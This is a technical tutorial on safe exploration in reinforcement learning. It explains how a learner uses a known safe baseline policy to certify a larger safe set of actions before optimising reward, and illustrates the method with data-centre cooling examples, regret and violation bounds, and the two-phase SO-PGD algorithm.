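# Learning the Safe Set from a Known Safe Policy Before Optimising Reward

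## The problem of optimising under a safety limit that is not known

Safe exploration is the problem of improving a system by trial while keeping some quantity, such as a temperature, an electrical load or a toxic side effect, below a fixed limit throughout. It is part of reinforcement learning, which studies programs ("learners") that improve by acting and observing the results. The limit is usually known, but the learner does not know which actions respect it. One strategy is to start with a way of operating that people already know to be safe, experiment around it until the data establish that a larger range of actions is safe too, and only then look for the best action in that range.

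Data-centre cooling motivated *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2017). A controller sets fan speeds and water flow. The cold air that reaches the servers must not exceed a threshold temperature, but at the start the controller has no model of how its settings affect that temperature. It does have a safe action, which is to run the fans and water very high. This is expensive, and any saving lets the air warm towards the limit.

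*Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, by Lazic, Lu and colleagues, tested the idea in a large working data centre in 2018. Their controller varied fans and valves at random for three hours, within a range that appeared safe from past records, then fitted a linear model and used it to minimise cost. They fitted a second model to a week of logs from the existing controllers, 56 times as much data, and a third to three hours in which the controller always took the action it currently estimated to be best. Under comparable conditions, the average running cost was 110 with the model from random exploration, 118 with the model from the logs and 140 with the third model. The logs contained little useful information because the old controllers had held everything nearly steady. The team estimated the potential saving at about 9% of server-floor cooling costs, though each test lasted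 only about a day.

Similar savings have been reported elsewhere. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites live experiments that saved 9% and 13% of cooling energy at two commercial sites, where the new controller met the comfort limits about as often as the old one. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14–21% in a production data centre, but lists safety during exploration as one of the method's difficulties. The safe range in the 2018 trial was based on operating records. The theoretical work instead computes this range from data, with a stated probability of error.

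### The terms, in one cooling room

In an invented example, a room has a temperature limit of 27 °C and a single dial that slows the fans by 0 to 100 points. With the fans at full speed, the room stays at 22 °C. Every ten points of slowing saves 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) an hour and warms the room by m degrees. The true value of m is 1, but the learner does not know it.

The *safe set* contains all actions or policies that truly satisfy the limit, here any slowing from 0 to 50 points. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness.) *Reward* is what the learner wants more of, here energy saved. *Cost*, in this literature, means the quantity under the limit, so here it is a temperature and not a sum of money. *Regret* is the total reward lost over the whole run of T rounds compared with always playing the best safe policy:

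R is the sum, over rounds t = 1, …, T, of the reward of the best safe policy minus the reward of the policy played in round t.

The best safe setting saves 50 kWh an hour compared with full fan speed, so a hundred hours at full speed add 5,000 kWh of regret. Theorists usually want regret to be *sublinear* in T, meaning that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer.

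The *baseline policy*, here full fan speed, is the one the operators know to be safe before learning starts. Its *baseline margin*, d, is the distance between its known cost and the limit, here 5 degrees. Another policy may be safer. If opening the water valves wide as well would cool the room to 20 °C, the *largest margin*, ρ, would be 7 degrees. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, call ρ the Slater margin, as many papers do. When there are several limits, they define both margins using the tightest one. The learner knows d but not ρ, and d can never exceed ρ.

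A third distance, the *safety gap of the optimum* Δ, is how far the best safe action lies below the limit. In this room, the best safe setting brings the air to exactly 27 °C, so Δ = 0. If slowing the fans by more than 30 points brought no further benefit, because the servers' own fans then had to run faster, the best safe setting would bring the air to 25 °C and Δ would be 2.

The *confidence set* is the range of models that the data have not ruled out, built to contain the true model with a stated probability. The *certified safe set* consists of the actions that satisfy the limit under every model in the confidence set. If the engineers can say in advance only that m lies between 0.5 and 2, the certified safe set stops at 25 points, because m could be as high as 2. Once experiments have narrowed m to between 0.8 and 1.25, the set extends to 40 points.

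Judging safety by the least favourable model in this way is called *pessimism*. The learner takes the opposite approach, *optimism*, to reward. If it were also unsure how much energy each setting saves, it would assume the largest saving consistent with the data, and so would try promising settings that it had not yet measured well. The algorithm in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) combines the two. It considers only actions that are safe for every parameter in the confidence set, and plays the one whose reward is highest under its most favourable parameter in that set.

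So far, the action chosen in one hour has not affected later hours, which makes the room a *bandit* problem. A linear bandit describes each action by p numbers (fan speed and valve opening would give p = 2) and assumes that reward and cost are weighted sums of those numbers. If heat builds up, so that each action affects the conditions for the next, the right model is a *constrained Markov decision process*. It has states, actions, rewards and a limit on the expected total cost of an episode, which is one run of fixed length. In this model, T counts episodes.

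### Why the learner needs a safe place to start

Suppose nobody knows a safe setting. The water valve has an unmarked handle with two positions. In one world, left opens the valve and holds the room at 22 °C, while right closes it and lets the room reach 34 °C. In the other world, the positions are reversed. Before the first hour the learner has no data, so it has to behave identically in both worlds. If it picks left with probability q, it overheats the room with probability 1 − q in the first world and q in the second, so in at least one world the probability of overheating is at least a half.

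Even if only the *expected* temperature has to stay within the limit, no value of q works in both worlds. The first world requires 34 − 12q ≤ 27, so q ≥ 7/12, and the second requires 22 + 12q ≤ 27, so q ≤ 5/12. The learner can identify the right position after an hour, but that is too late if there must be no violations from the first round onwards.

Without further assumptions, no learner can achieve sublinear regret while staying safe with high probability, even in a simple bandit. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, credit this general result to Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making*. Bernasconi and colleagues recovered sublinear regret by assuming that the learner knows one strategy strictly below the safety threshold. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online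 Learning with Unknown Constraints*, likewise call learning "impossible" without an initial set of actions that is safe under every model the learner considers possible. The safe starting point depends on the application. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, suggest a company's current strategy, and Stradi and colleagues suggest the "do-nothing" policy that many systems have.

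A method can appear to need no baseline when its model already includes a safe starting point. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026), which studies the choice of a drug dose, says that its algorithm needs no prior knowledge of a safe action, but in its model a dose of zero has zero cost and is therefore a safe place to start.

Knowing a safe action is also not enough by itself. At full fan speed the cooling room is at 22 °C whatever the value of m, so even a thousand hours at that speed would not narrow the range for m. The learner has to move the dial a little, and it can do so safely only because the baseline has some margin. Sridharan and Yoo prove more generally that when the actions certified so far give too little information about the limit, no safe learner can bring its average regret down to zero.

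*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows that if a strictly safe policy exists but is unknown, the learner can still keep its violation below a constant that does not grow with the number of episodes. However, it cannot guarantee zero violation without knowing such a policy.

### The procedure in five steps

1. Choose a baseline policy and establish its margin d. In the cooling room this is full fan speed, with d = 5 degrees.
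2. For n rounds, the *first phase*, play at or near the baseline and record what happens. The learner might slow the fans by random amounts between 0 and 25 points, all of which are safe even if m = 2.
3. Compute the confidence set from the data and certify every action that respects the limit under all the models in it. If m now lies between 0.8 and 1.25, the certified safe set grows from 25 points to 40.
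4. Decide whether to stop. The learner can return to step 2 and experiment in the larger region, or close the first phase, either after a number of rounds fixed in advance or once the remaining uncertainty falls below some tolerance.
5. For the other T − n rounds, the *second phase*, maximise reward inside the certified safe set. Most versions keep updating the confidence set as they go, so the certified region can still grow.

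Both phases add regret. Suppose the first phase lasts 200 hours. Random slowing between 0 and 25 points saves an average of 12.5 kWh an hour, which is 37.5 less than the best safe setting, so the phase adds 7,500 kWh of regret. Running at 40 points afterwards, with no further updates, loses 10 kWh an hour for the rest of the run. Another 200 hours of the same experiments would save 5,500 kWh less than running at 40 points. In a run of 10,000 hours, raising the certified limit by a single point would more than make up for this, because it would save another 9,600 kWh over the remaining hours. In a run of 1,000 hours, the experiments would have to raise the limit by more than nine points, and it can rise by at most ten.

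### What a promise of safety covers

Authors use the word "safe" for several different promises, and a learner can keep one of them while breaking another.

In the bandit work of Amani and colleagues and of Pacchiano and colleagues, each action's expected cost must be within the limit in every round. Low costs in some rounds can't make up for an action that breaks the limit in another. For example, an app that sends notifications must always choose a strategy whose expected opt-out rate is below the threshold, however well it did last week. A single noisy outcome may still exceed the limit, because the limit applies only to the expected cost.

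In constrained Markov decision processes, the limit usually applies to the expected total cost of an episode, which averages over both the randomness of the episode and the learner's own random choices. In the cooling room example, a setting might heat the room to 37 °C under the worst model. A policy that plays this setting with probability one third and the baseline otherwise has an expected temperature of 27 °C, so it meets the limit, but the room may still reach 37 °C in the hours when the risky setting is used. Stradi and colleagues use this kind of mixing to explore. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) observes that papers with zero violation generally need to assume both a bound on how bad any one violation can be and a baseline with a known amount of slack.

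A limit on every episode is much stricter than a limit on the average over all episodes, which lets good episodes cancel bad ones. Stradi and colleagues remark that avoiding a collision today does not repair yesterday's crash. For some uses, no limit on expected cost is strict enough. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) give the example of a Mars rover, where a single violation may end the mission. They work with limits on the cost of each step.

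Dragazis and Pacchiano put the limit on the *realised* cost, the one that actually occurs: in each round it must stay below the limit τ with probability at least 1 − δ. The difference matters most when the action changes the size of the noise as well as the average, as a larger drug dose may do. Their sufficient condition is

g × (average toxicity at full dose + κ√(2 log(1/δ))) ≤ τ,

where g is the response to the chosen dose as a fraction of the response to a full one, and κ bounds the scale of the noise. Put in illustrative numbers: average toxicity 0.4, τ = 0.5, κ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05. A limit on expected cost permits the full dose, since 0.4 is below 0.5. The realised-cost condition adds about 0.49 for noise and stops at g ≈ 0.56.

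The remaining promise concerns reward and has no separate cost. In *conservative* bandits, the learner's total expected reward must never fall below a fraction 1 − α of what the baseline would have earned by then. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) extends this from bandits to multi-step problems. Here past rounds do count, because rounds at the baseline build up credit. With α = 0.1 and a baseline that earns 10 a round, a hundred baseline rounds allow eleven rounds that earn nothing. That may suit a business protecting its revenue, but it would not stop a server room from overheating in any of those eleven rounds. Garcelon and colleagues also point out that the learner cannot make the same promise about the rewards it actually receives, since even the optimal policy can have an unlucky start.

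Nearly all of these guarantees hold "with high probability", and in the work on hard limits the phrase covers the whole run. Liu and colleagues require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all K episodes respect the limit. Here δ is the chance that the confidence set misses the true model at some point. If it never does, there are no violations. A separate 99% guarantee for each round would be far weaker. Over a thousand independent rounds, each with a 1% chance of a violation, at least one violation would be almost certain.

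A guarantee that covers all rounds together needs only moderately wider confidence intervals than one that covers each round separately. If each of a thousand rounds gets a thousandth of a total error probability of 1%, typical intervals widen by a factor of about 1.6, because their width grows only with the square root of log(1/δ), where δ is the error probability per round. The theorem in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers all T iterations together with probability at least 1 − Tδ, so the user has to divide the total error probability by T to choose δ.

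Realised-cost limits are the exception. Dragazis and Pacchiano separate two error probabilities, one for the model estimate and one for the noise in each round. The second recurs every time the learner acts. Lu and colleagues similarly warn that their guarantee covers one trajectory, so an operator who runs the same trajectory many times accumulates risk.

### Origins

The division into two phases goes back to *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018). Its algorithm, StageOpt, first expands the safe region and then optimises within it, whereas earlier methods interleaved the two. Sui and colleagues used it to tune spinal cord stimulation for patients with spinal injuries. In 2019 Amani and colleagues applied the two phases to linear bandits with Safe-LUCB and bounded its regret. Liu and colleagues extended the approach to constrained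 Markov decision processes in 2021 with OptPess-LP, which plays only the baseline until its estimates are good enough to allow other policies. In October 2026 Zuo and Stradi instead used the first phase to search for a policy with a larger margin than the baseline's.

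## Choosing a baseline policy and checking its margin

A baseline must be safe, its cost must be strictly below the limit, and the learner must have an upper bound on that cost that is also below the limit.

The first episode shows why the margin has to be positive. Suppose an episode has H steps, each costing between 0 and 1, so that its total cost is at most H. The limit is τ and the baseline costs c₀. At this point the learner knows nothing about any other policy. Stradi and colleagues let it explore anyway, by playing the baseline with probability

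λ = (H − τ) / (H − c₀)

and an untested policy otherwise. Even if the untested policy costs the maximum H, the expected cost comes to exactly τ. The probability of exploring is 1 − λ = d/(H − c₀). In the earlier cooling-room example it was one third. A baseline of 26 °C would bring it down to 1/11. A baseline at exactly 27 °C would leave no room to explore at all.

The margin also affects the regret bound. For OptPess-LP, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues, the bound's leading term is proportional to 1/d, so halving the baseline's margin d doubles that term.

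For the third requirement, Stradi and colleagues assume that the learner knows the baseline's cost exactly. Zuo and Stradi need only an upper bound on that cost, from which they compute d. If the engineers can guarantee only that full fan speed keeps the room below 24 °C, the learner must use d = 3 even though the true margin is 5. Learning is then slower but no less safe, whereas overstating the margin can make the certified safe set too large.

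### Where a baseline can come from

The policy already in operation is usually the first candidate, because its logs show its cost under real conditions. In the 2018 data-centre trial, the old controllers' logs were a poor guide to other settings, but that matters less here because the check concerns only the policy that produced the logs. A greater difficulty is that operators may have tuned the policy for reward until little margin was left. A more cautious version, with the fans running somewhat faster than usual, may then be the better baseline, although it earns less reward and needs its own check. Logs also cover only the conditions under which the policy ran, so winter logs do not establish a margin for July.

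The baseline can also be a new policy, trained on logged data and not yet run. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) describes how to fit a set of plausible models to the data and train a policy with a penalty for leaving the region the data cover. The policy has to stay within the limit under every model in the set, so its safety depends on the set containing the true model.

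Logs from careful operation make this harder because they contain few or no violations. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) studies data with no unsafe samples and a cost signal that only distinguishes safe from unsafe. In such a log, a room at 22 °C and a room at 26.9 °C have the same label, so the data can't show how much margin there was. The paper supplements the data with a written description of the safety limit.

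When a simulator is available, Wendl and colleagues start from its predictions and a bound on how far reality can differ from them for each state and action. The baseline must be safe for every system within that bound. Its safety therefore depends on the bound being correct, and the bound has to come from outside the simulator.

The remaining source is a worst-case calculation, which needs no data. Suppose the cost of an action x, a list of p numbers, is a weighted sum μ·x. The learner does not know the weights μ, but it does know that their length ‖μ‖ is at most M. Then

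μ·x ≤ ‖μ‖ ‖x‖ ≤ M ‖x‖,

so every action with ‖x‖ ≤ τ/M respects the limit, whatever the weights are. These actions form a ball around zero. Amani and colleagues draw the first-phase actions of Safe-LUCB from a set of this kind. In their more general version a known matrix B first transforms the action, and the condition becomes ‖Bx‖ ≤ τ/M. The cooling room's initial range of 25 points was the one-dimensional case: 5 degrees of margin, divided by at most 2 degrees for every ten points.

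The ball can be much smaller than the safe set. Take p = 2, τ = 1, M = 2 and true weights (1, 0). Every action whose first coordinate is at most 1 is safe, however large the second coordinate, but the ball has a radius of 0.5. Doubling M halves the radius and divides the volume by 2^p, which is about 1,000 when p = 10. But if M is too small, the guarantee fails.

The calculation also depends on the cost being linear and on the zero action having zero cost. The zero action is therefore already a safe baseline with margin τ, and the bound on the weights ensures that actions close enough to it are also safe, which gives the learner a region in which to experiment.

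### Checking the margin from logs

Hoeffding's inequality turns a log into a bound on the baseline's cost. If n independent episodes each cost between 0 and 1, the probability that the true mean exceeds the logged average by ε or more is at most

exp(−2nε²).

With ε = 0.05 and a 1% chance of error, this gives n = ln(100) / (2 × 0.05²), or about 920 episodes. If their average cost is 0.30 and the limit is 0.40, the operator can state with 99% confidence that the true mean is below 0.35, and should give the learner a margin of 0.05, not 0.10. Bounding the mean from below as well would take about 1,060 episodes, but safety requires only the upper bound.

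Narrowing the margin ε takes many more episodes than raising the confidence. Raising the confidence to 99.9% takes about 1,380 episodes, while narrowing ε to 0.01 takes about 23,000. Longer episodes also need more data. If an episode has ten steps, each with a cost of up to 1, bounding its total cost to within 0.05 takes a hundred times as many episodes, or about 92,000. Liu and colleagues allow noise that can push an observed cost outside the range 0 to 1. Their version of the inequality has exp(−nε²) on the right, which doubles the number of observations needed.

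The episodes must be independent runs of the baseline itself, under the conditions the learner will face. Nine hundred consecutive hours of mild weather contain far less information than nine hundred independent hours, because neighbouring hours resemble each other.

Low variation in the logged costs is not a safe reason to accept a shorter log. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* that an unsafe action can show no variation in cost until a rare, high-cost outcome occurs. For example, a policy with a cost of 1 in a tenth of episodes and 0 in the rest has a mean cost of 0.1, but it has about a one-in-eight chance of producing twenty zero-cost episodes in a row. Hoeffding's bound avoids this problem because it does not shrink when the observed variation is small.

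### Measuring the baseline's cost during the run

OptPess-LP normally takes the baseline's exact cost as an input. In Appendix E of their paper, Liu and colleagues show that any upper bound below the limit will do, and that the learner can obtain one by running the baseline. Scale the costs so that an episode's total lies between 0 and 1. After k runs, the average is within

w(k) = √(log(2T/δ) / k)

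of the true cost, with probability at least 1 − δ for all k together. The learner stops at the first k for which the limit exceeds the average by at least 3w(k), and gives OptPess-LP the average plus w(k) as the baseline's cost.

With the same probability, this figure is at least the true cost and at most halfway between the true cost and the limit. OptPess-LP therefore works with at least half of the true margin, and the leading term of its regret bound at most doubles. The number of runs is at most 1 + 16 log(2T/δ)/d². With a true cost of 0.3, a limit of 0.5, T = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 6,700 runs. If the averages stay close to the true cost, the learner stops after about 3,800 runs and gives OptPess-LP a margin of about 0.13, compared with the true margin of 0.2.

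For episodes of H steps, the appendix gives a radius that is smaller by a factor of √H. This looks like a mistake, because the total of several costs generally varies more than a single cost. Scaling each episode's total to between 0 and 1 avoids the problem, but also divides the margin by H.

Appendix E removes the need to know the baseline's cost, but someone still has to know that the baseline is safe, since an unsafe one would break the limit in each of these runs. If the margin is very small, the stopping condition may never hold, and the learner then plays the baseline to the end. This is safe, but regret grows in proportion to T.

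### When nobody knows a safe policy

Without a baseline, the learner cannot guarantee zero violations from the first round, but it can still limit the total violation, which can be counted in two ways. The *net* violation adds up the amounts by which episodes exceed the limit and subtracts the amounts by which others stay below it. The *positive-only* violation adds up only the excesses. If a learner alternates between 0.1 above the limit and 0.1 below it for 10,000 episodes, its net violation is zero and its positive-only violation is 500.

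*Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that the net violation can be zero even when the positive-only violation grows linearly with the number of episodes. If the positive-only violation is sublinear, the net violation must be too.

OptPess-PrimalDual, the second algorithm of Liu and colleagues, bounds the net violation by a constant. It requires knowing the cost c₀ < τ of some policy, but not the policy itself. Let d = τ − c₀. In each episode, the algorithm runs the policy with the highest reward minus weighted cost. The weight on cost rises after an episode whose estimated cost exceeds a tightened limit, τ − εₖ, and falls otherwise. The tightening εₖ shrinks roughly as 1/√k, where k is the episode number. At first εₖ is larger than d, so there may be no policy that meets the tightened limit, and the learner may exceed the real limit τ. In later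 episodes the algorithm targets a cost below τ, and the resulting slack offsets the early excess in the net violation.

For S states and A actions, the length of this early period is of order

C = H⁴S³A/d²,

up to a logarithmic factor, and the net violation is of order C(H − τ) + H²√(S³AC). Neither depends on T. Regret is of order (H³/d)√(S³AT), again up to logarithms, plus a term that does not grow with T. "Constant" does not mean small, however. With ten states, four actions, ten steps and d = 1, C is already 40 million episodes before any numerical factors. This is an upper bound, and actual runs may do far better, but it gives an operator little to rely on in a run of a few thousand episodes.

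CV-OPS, by Stradi and colleagues, gives a constant bound on the positive-only violation and needs no margin as input. It first searches for a baseline with two learning algorithms, one that chooses policies to reduce violation and another that shifts weight towards whichever limit the policies break most. The search stops once the accumulated slack outweighs both algorithms' learning errors and the sampling noise. CV-OPS then takes a random mixture of the policies played so far as its baseline and makes a cautious estimate of the mixture's margin. With high probability, this estimate is at least ρ/2 and no greater than the true margin. CV-OPS then runs the safe algorithm that Stradi and colleagues use when they have a baseline from the start.

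All the violations therefore occur during the search, which lasts at most a constant times 1/ρ⁴ episodes. The total violation is of the same order, and regret is of order √T/min(ρ, ρ²) + 1/ρ⁴. Halving the largest margin multiplies the bound on violations by sixteen. Stradi and colleagues say that the search bound would improve to 1/ρ² if the algorithm choosing the policies had a regret bound without a logarithmic factor in time. They also prove that any algorithm whose violation grows more slowly than √T must have regret of at least order √T/ρ on some problems.

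*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) presents FlexDOME, which also keeps the positive-only violation constant up to logarithmic factors. FlexDOME tightens the limit by an amount that shrinks slowly enough to cover the likely error in each episode, so it does not rely on later slack to offset earlier excess. Its regret bound is of order T^(5/6), which for a million episodes is 100,000, compared with 1,000 for √T, ignoring constants. This comparison is slightly unfair to FlexDOME because its regret also counts only episodes that fall short of the best safe policy and gives no credit for those that beat it by breaking the limit. FlexDOME needs the margin of some strictly safe policy as an input.

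An operator who can tolerate slightly exceeding the cost limit throughout learning may learn much faster. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, call this *relaxed feasibility*. After about SAH³/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, their algorithm returns a policy whose reward is within ε of the best safe policy's and whose cost exceeds the limit by at most ε. Learning without a cost limit takes about as many episodes. If the returned policy must stay within the limit, the number rises by a factor of H²/ρ², which is 100 for ten steps and ρ = 1.

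Both results apply to the policy returned at the end, a random mixture of those used in training. During training, the algorithm controls only the net violation. This may be acceptable in a test facility that later hands over a finished controller, but not where training runs can do damage.

Zuo, Stradi and colleagues limit the expected cost of every step and count only the excesses. Their learner, SVAE, keeps every action that the data have not yet ruled out as unsafe, the opposite of a certified safe set. It requires a safe policy to exist from the starting state, but that policy may be exactly at the limit, with no margin. The total violation is at most of order H√(SAT) + S²AH², up to logarithmic factors. If every action that breaks the cost limit does so by at least g, the bound becomes SAH/g + S²AH², which grows only logarithmically with T. Large excesses are easy to detect, so the learner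 soon drops the actions that cause them, but an action only slightly over the limit can stay in use for a long time, adding a little to the total at each step.

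## Collecting data near the baseline and certifying a larger safe set

Playing the baseline repeatedly reveals little beyond its own cost, as with full fan speed in the cooling room. Suppose an action x is a pair of numbers, such as a fan setting and a valve setting, and its cost is a weighted sum μ·x with unknown weights μ = (μ₁, μ₂). The baseline is (1, 0), its cost is 0.6 and the limit is 1. Because the baseline's valve setting is zero, its cost equals μ₁, and no amount of data from it can determine μ₂. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem. For example, the weights (0.6, 0) and (0.6, 1.9) are equally consistent with the baseline data, but the action (0, 1) would cost 0 under the first, which is within the limit, and 1.9 under the second, which exceeds it.

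The learner has to vary its actions in every direction that might affect cost. A simple way is to add a random disturbance to the baseline, small enough that the action would be safe even under the least favourable weights. In *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints*, Chaudhary and Kalathil (2021) build this idea into a complete two-phase algorithm called safe online projected gradient descent (SO-PGD).

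SO-PGD's setting is harder than a linear bandit in one respect. The learner minimises a loss (the opposite of a reward) that can change arbitrarily from round to round, and it sees each loss only after acting. The limits stay fixed, and the learner observes a noisy cost for every action it plays. It knows in advance that the weights have length at most M and every action has length at most L. SO-PGD can handle several limits, but a single limit τ is enough to show how it works.

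### How far from the baseline it is safe to go

In each of the n rounds of the first phase, SO-PGD plays

x = (1 − γ)x₀ + γζ,

where x₀ is the baseline and ζ is a fresh random vector of length at most 1, with mean zero and the same variance in every direction. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the disturbance. Chaudhary and Kalathil choose γ = d/M, the baseline margin divided by the bound on the weights. In the example, if M = 2, then γ = 0.4/2 = 0.2, and the learner plays (0.8, 0) plus a random vector of length up to 0.2.

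With c₀ again the baseline's cost, the perturbed action costs (1 − γ)c₀ + γ(μ·ζ), and μ·ζ can't exceed M. The action is therefore safe, whatever the weights, if

(1 − γ)c₀ + γM ≤ τ, or equivalently γ(M − c₀) ≤ d.

The choice γ = d/M meets this condition when c₀ is zero or more, because M − c₀ is then at most M, but it may not when c₀ is negative. For example, if c₀ = −0.5, τ = 0.5 and M = 2, then d = 1 and γ = 0.5, so the worst-case cost is 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.75, which is over the limit of 0.5. The paper's lemma does not state that the baseline's cost must be non-negative, but the last step of its proof relies on this.

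Negative costs are common in practice, because a floor is a limit with the sign reversed. "Humidity must stay above 40%" becomes "minus humidity must stay below −40%". The repair is to use

γ = d/(M − c₀),

computed separately for each limit, with the smallest result taken and never more than 1. In the case above this gives 0.4, and the worst-case cost is exactly 0.5. For the baseline with cost 0.6, the same formula permits a larger disturbance than the original one, 0.4/1.4 ≈ 0.286 instead of 0.2.

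One of Chaudhary and Kalathil's simulations has negative baseline costs. The safe set is a triangle, the baseline is (0.25, 0.25), and two of the three limits require a coordinate to be non-negative. With M = √2, the length of the longest weight vector, the original formula gives γ ≈ 0.177 and the repaired formula gives γ ≈ 0.150. The exploratory actions still all stayed inside the triangle, because the weight vectors of the two non-negativity limits have length 1, well below M.

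Related algorithms avoid the problem by using a different denominator. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2019) sets a floor on expected reward. When the actions form a ball of radius 1, it divides the margin by 2M, which works for either sign because no two actions in the ball are more than 2 apart. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2025) also sets a reward floor, but divides by M plus an upper bound on the baseline's reward. This is the repaired formula, because under a reward floor the baseline's "cost" is minus its reward.

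The perturbed action must also be one the learner can take. A fan can't turn at a negative speed, and a baseline at the edge of the possible settings can't be moved past that edge. Khezeli and Bitar draw their random vectors from the set of available actions, which is convex, so any mixture of two available actions is also available.

### From measurements to a certified set

After n plays, the learner has n actions x₁, …, xₙ and n noisy costs y₁, …, yₙ. It summarises the actions in a p × p matrix,

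V = rI + x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and r is a small positive constant that keeps V invertible. For any direction u of length 1, the number uᵀVu is r plus the sum of the squared components of the actions along u. It measures how much information the learner has collected in that direction.

In the two-dimensional example, let the random vectors be uniform on the unit circle, so that each of their components has an average square of ½. With γ = 0.2, a play adds on average

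0.8² + 0.2²/2 = 0.66 along the baseline, and 0.2²/2 = 0.02 across it.

The learner thus collects information about μ₂ 33 times more slowly than about μ₁. With γ = 0.286, the rates are 0.55 for μ₁ and 0.041 for μ₂, and the ratio falls to about 13. More dimensions make the problem worse, because the disturbance is spread across all of them and each gets only γ²/p per play.

The learner then estimates the weights by regularised least squares:

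μ̂ = V⁻¹(y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ).

These are the weights that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors plus r times their own squared length. The confidence set consists of every weight vector v for which

√((v − μ̂)ᵀV(v − μ̂)) ≤ β, with β = σ√(p log((1 + nL²/r)/δ)) + M√r.

Here σ is the scale of the noise and δ is the permitted probability of error. The first part of β covers the noise, and the second covers the bias that r introduces. The set is an ellipsoid around μ̂, narrower in directions with more information. With m limits, SO-PGD builds one such set for each and replaces δ with δ/m.

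To certify an action x, the learner needs its highest cost under any weights in the ellipsoid. That maximum has a simple formula, so the certified safe set consists of all x with

μ̂·x + β√(xᵀV⁻¹x) ≤ τ.

An action x is in this set if its estimated cost plus β times the uncertainty about x is within the limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, every action in the set is safe.

Suppose the true weights are (0.6, 1.2), with σ = 0.1, δ = 0.01, r = 0.01, L = 1 and n = 1,000. Then β ≈ 0.77, and the uncertainty term is about 0.03 for the action (1, 0) and 0.17 for (0, 1). If the estimate equals the true weights, the learner can certify actions (0, v) for v up to 1/(1.2 + 0.17) ≈ 0.73, while the true boundary is at 0.83. Before collecting any data, the learner could use only the bound on the weights, which certifies v up to τ/M = 0.5.

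Using μ̂ without the uncertainty term would be unsafe. In a simulation by Chaudhary and Kalathil with a square safe set, the safe region estimated by least squares alone extended past the true boundary in places, while the certified set stayed inside it.

The formula for β is conservative, partly because it also covers learners that choose each action based on earlier results. The first phase of SO-PGD doesn't do this, because its random vectors don't depend on the data. Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour (2019), in *Safe Convex Learning under Uncertain Constraints*, point out that when the actions are fixed in advance, the learner can size the ellipsoid from the chi-squared distribution, provided the noise is Gaussian. In the example, with r set to zero, this would cut β from 0.77 to about 0.30 and move the certified boundary from 0.73 to 0.79 without more data.

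Usmanova and colleagues also drop the assumption that the learner knows the limit. Their cost has an unknown constant term as well as unknown weights, so the learner no longer knows the cost of the zero action. Uncertainty then grows with distance from the average of the measured actions rather than from zero, which removes most of what the learner seemed to know in the example. Repeating (0.8, 0) now mainly reveals the cost at that point. The learner finds out how cost changes with the action only from the disturbances, at 0.02 per play in both directions.

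### How fast the certified set grows

The smallest eigenvalue of V, written λ_min, is the amount of information in the direction that the learner has explored least. In the example it is about 20 after 1,000 plays, compared with 660 along the baseline. For any action of length at most L,

√(xᵀV⁻¹x) ≤ L/√λ_min,

so a single number limits the uncertainty about every action at once. The estimated cost can be too high by up to β times this amount, and the learner then adds the same amount again as a precaution. It follows that the learner certifies every action whose true cost satisfies

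μ·x ≤ τ − 2βL/√λ_min.

The certified set therefore contains everything that would still be safe if the limit were tightened by 2βL/√λ_min. If even one direction remains unexplored, λ_min stays near r and the guarantee is too weak to be useful, no matter how many rounds the learner has played.

With random vectors on the unit sphere, each play adds at least γ²/p on average in every direction, so λ_min grows in proportion to n. Chance could still leave one direction short. Chaudhary and Kalathil use an inequality for random matrices to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the smallest eigenvalue reaches at least half its expected growth once

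n ≥ (8L²p/γ²) log(p/δ).

Substituting this into the tightening gives at most

2βL√(2p)/(γ√n).

Apart from the slow logarithmic growth of β, the error shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many plays. In the example, going from 1,000 plays to 4,000 moves the certified boundary from 0.73 to 0.78 and cuts the distance to the true boundary from 0.10 to 0.06. The general guarantee is much weaker. At 4,000 plays it covers only actions with a cost of 0.75 or less, whereas the learner in the example certifies (0, 0.78), which has a cost of 0.93.

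The baseline margin d affects the tightening through γ = d/M. The tightening is proportional to M/(d√n), so a baseline with half the margin needs four times as many plays for the same accuracy. The regret proof for SO-PGD also requires the tightened set to contain the baseline, so the tightening must be no larger than d. This takes a number of plays proportional to 1/d⁴, so halving the margin requires sixteen times as many plays.

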